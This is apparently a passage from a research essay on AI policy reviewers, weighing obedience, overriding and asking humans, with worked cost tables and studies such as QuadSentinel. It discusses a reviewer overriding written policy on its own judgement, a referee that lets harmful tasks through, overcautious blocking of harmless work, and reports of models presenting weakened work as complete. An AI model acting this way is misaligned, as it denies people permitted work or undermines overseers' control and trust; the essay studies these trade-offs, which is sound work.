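Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied whether a machine should follow orders that may be mistaken. In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person knows what she wants, and the robot has to infer it from her orders. She tends to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

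P(order a) ∝ exp(Q(a; θ) / β)

Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with preferences θ, and β determines how often she errs. She almost always gives the best order when β is close to zero, and her orders become almost random when it is very large.

The researchers compare the robot with one that always obeys. They define the autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

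A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person's orders. Likewise, a literal reviewer can't do better than its policy. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than an obedient one. If the person ever makes a mistake, the best robot won't always obey.

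The result changes when the robot's model of the person is wrong. In simulations where the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action, robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed too often but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

A reviewer's model could easily be incomplete. Suppose the shop has promised its gold customers refunds on old orders, and the promise appears only in a letter to them. A reviewer that knows about costs and fraud but not about the promise might conclude that rule 1 permits these refunds by mistake. A reviewer that acted on that conclusion more confidently would cause the shop to break more promises.

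Milli and colleagues also designed a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. With a good model, its choice should almost always match the order, so if the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

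A shop could run a similar trial by having a reviewer record its suspicions on past actions without acting on them. Let Q be the share of actions on which it suspects a fault and e the policy error rate. Even if the reviewer caught every policy error, the share of its suspicions that were correct, p, could not exceed

p ≤ e / Q

If the shop believes its policy is wrong for about 5% of actions, and the reviewer suspects it is wrong for 20%, at most a quarter of those suspicions can be correct. More generally, if a reviewer suspects policy errors at more than twice the rate they occur, most of its suspicions must be wrong. The shop can work this out without checking the suspicions, provided its estimate of the error rate is reasonable.

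The robot's position is easier than the reviewer's because the robot keeps receiving new orders and learns more about the person from each one. A reviewer that applies rule 4 a thousand times learns nothing more about the rule's author unless someone corrects a verdict or answers a question. Milli and colleagues concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

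### Acting on a suspicion

Suppose the policy is wrong for 5% of actions. Suppose also that the reviewer suspects a fault in 80% of those cases and in 10% of the cases where the policy is right. For 10,000 actions, this gives the following results.

| | Policy wrong | Policy right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer suspects a fault | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Reviewer suspects nothing | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
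| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 suspicions (29.6%) are correct. The reviewer seems good at recognising faults, but it has 19 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to find a real error. The next table shows what happens if it treats every suspicion the same way.

| Response to a suspicion | Right decisions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule, with or without a flag | 9,500 (95%) | 0 |
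| Override the rule | 8,950 (89.5%) | 0 |
| Ask a person who is always right | 9,900 (99%) | 1,350 |
| Ask a person who is right 90% of the time | 9,765 (97.65%) | 1,350 |

Overriding the policy corrects 400 decisions but makes 950 correct ones wrong. It would improve accuracy, and so exceed the limit set by the policy, only if more than half of the suspicions were correct. Asking a person works much better because a wrong suspicion then leads to an unnecessary question instead of a wrong decision. Even if that person is always right, accuracy stays below 100% because the reviewer never asks about the 100 errors it didn't suspect.

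Suppose a more selective reviewer suspects only 60% of the wrong cases but also only 2% of the right ones. It would correctly suspect 300 cases and falsely suspect 190, so 61% of its suspicions would be correct. Overriding the policy in all 490 cases would raise accuracy to 96.1%. Asking the person who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 97.5%, nearly as high as before, with 490 questions instead of 1,350.

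These detection rates are assumptions. Habib and colleagues' check detected 84% of the real translation errors, but it did so by comparing each rule with a source sentence. A reviewer looking for faults in the policy itself has no source sentence to compare it with.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking helps only if the person answers well enough. When the reviewer suspects a fault, the policy is still right with probability 1 − p. If the person is right with probability h, asking about every suspicion changes overall accuracy by

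Q × [h − (1 − p)]

In the example, 1 − p is 70.4%. Anyone who answers correctly less often than that makes the decisions worse than they would be if the reviewer simply applied the policy.

This figure matters because people might answer without thinking. A clerk who looks up the written rule and confirms it will be right on 70.4% of suspicions, so accuracy will stay at 95% and the shop will have wasted 1,350 questions. A clerk who always accepts the reviewer's suspicion will be right on 29.6% of them, and accuracy will fall to 89.5%, the same as if the reviewer had overridden the rules itself. To gain anything, the shop has to ask someone who knows more about the intended policy than the rules contain. Bauer and colleagues' interviews suggest that this may not be the person who edits the rules.

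The cost of a question also matters. If a wrong decision costs L and a question costs c, asking is worthwhile when

c < L × [h − (1 − p)]

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $20. A question is worth up to $5.93 if the person answering is always right and up to $3.93 if she is right 90% of the time. In the second case, the shop asks about five questions for each additional right decision. That might be acceptable if each answer takes a minute, but not if a manager spends half an hour reading a customer's history.

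Experience with warnings suggests that people who receive many requests stop considering each one carefully. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the alerts often didn't matter for the patient, so the figures don't show how often doctors were wrong. But frequent false alarms give people good reason to expect the next alert to be false too. In the refund example, about seven in ten questions would be false alarms.

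The way a system presents a warning can greatly affect how people respond. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. Users of both browsers ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious sites. Like shop managers, browser users and doctors want to get on with their own work, but neither study measured how often managers answer an AI reviewer correctly.

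How often a system asks questions depends on how much doubt it requires first. In Zhang and colleagues' test of OpenAI's Model Spec, a majority of judges failed all five models' answers in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement. The share rose to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. A company that asked a person whenever any of its reviewers had a doubt might therefore ask far more often than one that waited until most of them did.

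A reviewer can save time by asking about a rule instead of an action. If hundreds of suspicions concern refunds during fraud reviews, one answer can settle them all, and a manager can spend longer on it. But a mistaken answer will also apply to them all. A manager who is tired of questions may even reply with a rule that permits too much, as many administrators in Xu and colleagues' study did when they fixed access denials.

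### A referee that sets rules aside

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that doesn't always enforce its formal rules. A state tracker records facts about each action as true or false, a threat watcher scores how suspicious each agent's behaviour has been, and a policy verifier checks whether the facts violate the rules. A language model called the referee makes the final decision and can allow an action even if the verifier reports a violation.

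The researchers illustrate this with an invented scenario. A policy forbids agents to delete critical system files but defines "critical" poorly. An agent tries to delete a log from a folder for temporary files, and the tracker wrongly marks the log as critical because it associates log files with important parts of the system. The verifier reports a violation, but the referee considers the context and allows the deletion. Later, a human expert reviews the case and rewrites the definition.

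In this scenario, the referee departs from the formal result but still follows the prose policy, since the temporary log isn't a critical file. It corrects a checking error that a vague definition made more likely. The reviewer at the refund desk would have the harder task of departing from the written policy itself, because the plain words of rule 1 permit the refund that the shop wants to stop.

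The expert's repair also has problems. It changed the definition's test from whether a file is "critical to system operation" to whether it is "outside of /tmp/ AND (/etc/ OR /boot/)". On a typical Linux computer, /tmp holds temporary files, /etc holds settings and /boot holds files needed to start the machine. The expert presumably wanted to protect files in /etc and /boot. On that reading, the definition leaves out essential programs stored in other folders. But the words could also mean files outside all three folders, which would leave /etc and /boot unprotected. The rule is still unclear, and a reviewer that applied the new version literally could do more damage than the old false alarm did.

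In another invented scenario, an agent searches the web for information about illegal online markets. The tracker marks this as illegal activity, but the referee allows the search because reading about the markets isn't a crime. In a third, an agent creates thousands of empty files to exhaust the computer's resources. No rule covers this, so the referee allows it. In these examples, the referee uses its judgement to permit actions that the formal rules block, but not to stop a harmful action that the rules omit.

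Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of reviewing blocked actions a second time. In their system, a small model decides first and passes only its denials to a stronger model. They tested the system on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, using models from OpenAI's older GPT-4o family.

| | Harmful tasks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Denials final | 100% | 34.1% |
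| Stronger model reconsiders denials | 85.2% | 2.3% |

The percentages fit a test with 88 harmful and 88 harmless tasks. The second look would then have released 28 harmless tasks and 13 harmful ones. If a wrongful refusal cost $5 and a harmful action cost $400, as in the earlier refund example, the second look would save $140 and lose $5,200. It might still be worthwhile for organisations with different costs, since a system that blocks a third of all harmless work may be unusable. A design that reconsiders only denials will tend to make a reviewer more permissive.

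### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that build reviewers on commercial models also need to know how those models are trained to treat instructions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says it wants its models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A shop's refund policy would usually reach the model as a developer instruction.

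In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the revised Spec of October 2026 that warns against following instructions "only literally", because this fails in cases people didn't foresee. The same passage also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise the possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. The Spec extends this approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

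According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also tells models to check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection, and to flag disagreements. This favours asking and flagging over silent overriding. It helps less with deciding how strong a suspicion must be before a model holds up someone's work. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

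Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which consists mainly of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules but acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. These are largely the arguments for literal review. Anthropic reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where it has reason to doubt the model's judgement.

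The constitution says Claude should generally follow an ordinary business instruction that seems odd if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one. Its example is an airline that tells a customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. The rule looks unhelpful, but the airline may not want the assistant to appear to predict delays. Claude should give companies less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do.

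Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about declining part of a task and should not present a weakened version as complete. AlShikh's results suggest that Claude models often didn't meet this standard in late 2026, at least when drafting documents. A developer's stated position isn't enough to predict how a reviewer will behave, so a company would need to test the model with the company's own policy.

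### Suspected over-permission and over-restriction

The accuracy figures treat every mistake as equally bad. At the refund desk, a wrongful payment costs $400 and a wrongful refusal $5, so the best response depends on which kind of mistake the reviewer suspects. Let a be the cost of applying the policy when it is wrong, and b the cost of overriding it when it is right. Overriding costs less on average than applying the policy when

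p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b)

If the reviewer suspects that the policy permits too much, a is $400 and b is $5, so overriding the policy is cheaper than applying it if the suspicion has more than a 1.2% chance of being correct. If the reviewer suspects that the policy refuses too much, a is $5 and b is $400, and that chance must be more than 98.8%.

The next table applies these costs to suspicions that are correct 29.6% of the time, with questions that cost $4 each.

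| Response | Average cost, suspected over-permission | Average cost, suspected over-restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the policy | $118.52 | $1.48 |
| Override it | $3.52 | $281.48 |
| Ask a person who is always right | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Ask a person who is right 90% of the time | $16.20 | $32.30 |

With these costs, the shop would want the reviewer to stop a payment that looks improper. If a refusal looks too strict, the shop would want the reviewer to apply the rule and flag it. For a suspicious payment, overriding is slightly cheaper than asking only because the shop puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at $5. If a wrongful refusal drove away enough customers to cost $50 on average, overriding would cost $35.19, and asking would be much cheaper.

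A company could build this difference into its reviewer by letting it be stricter than the policy but never more lenient. The reviewer would then permit only what the policy permits, so an agent couldn't persuade it to allow a forbidden action. Anthropic's constitution has a similar asymmetry, in that Claude should be more careful with requests to unlock behaviour than with requests to be more cautious. In QuadSentinel's examples, the referee does the opposite and uses its judgement to allow actions that the formal rules block.

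Letting a reviewer add restrictions also has risks. A reviewer with a threshold of 1.2% would refuse actions on very slight suspicion, and most of those actions would be proper. The $5 estimate would be too low once customers had to call repeatedly about ordinary refunds. The shop might then add a much broader permission to stop the complaints, and lose more than the reviewer had saved. Holding an action is often safer than refusing it, because a manager can release a proper refund an hour later and the customer may hardly notice the delay.

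Wrongly denying access can also do more harm than wrongly granting it. Jerry, the laboratory manager in Bauer and colleagues' interviews, would have wanted many more people to go in and shut down equipment during a fire. A reviewer that could only add restrictions would keep them out. Asking Jerry would work only if he could answer within seconds, so it would be better for him to write the exception into the policy in advance.
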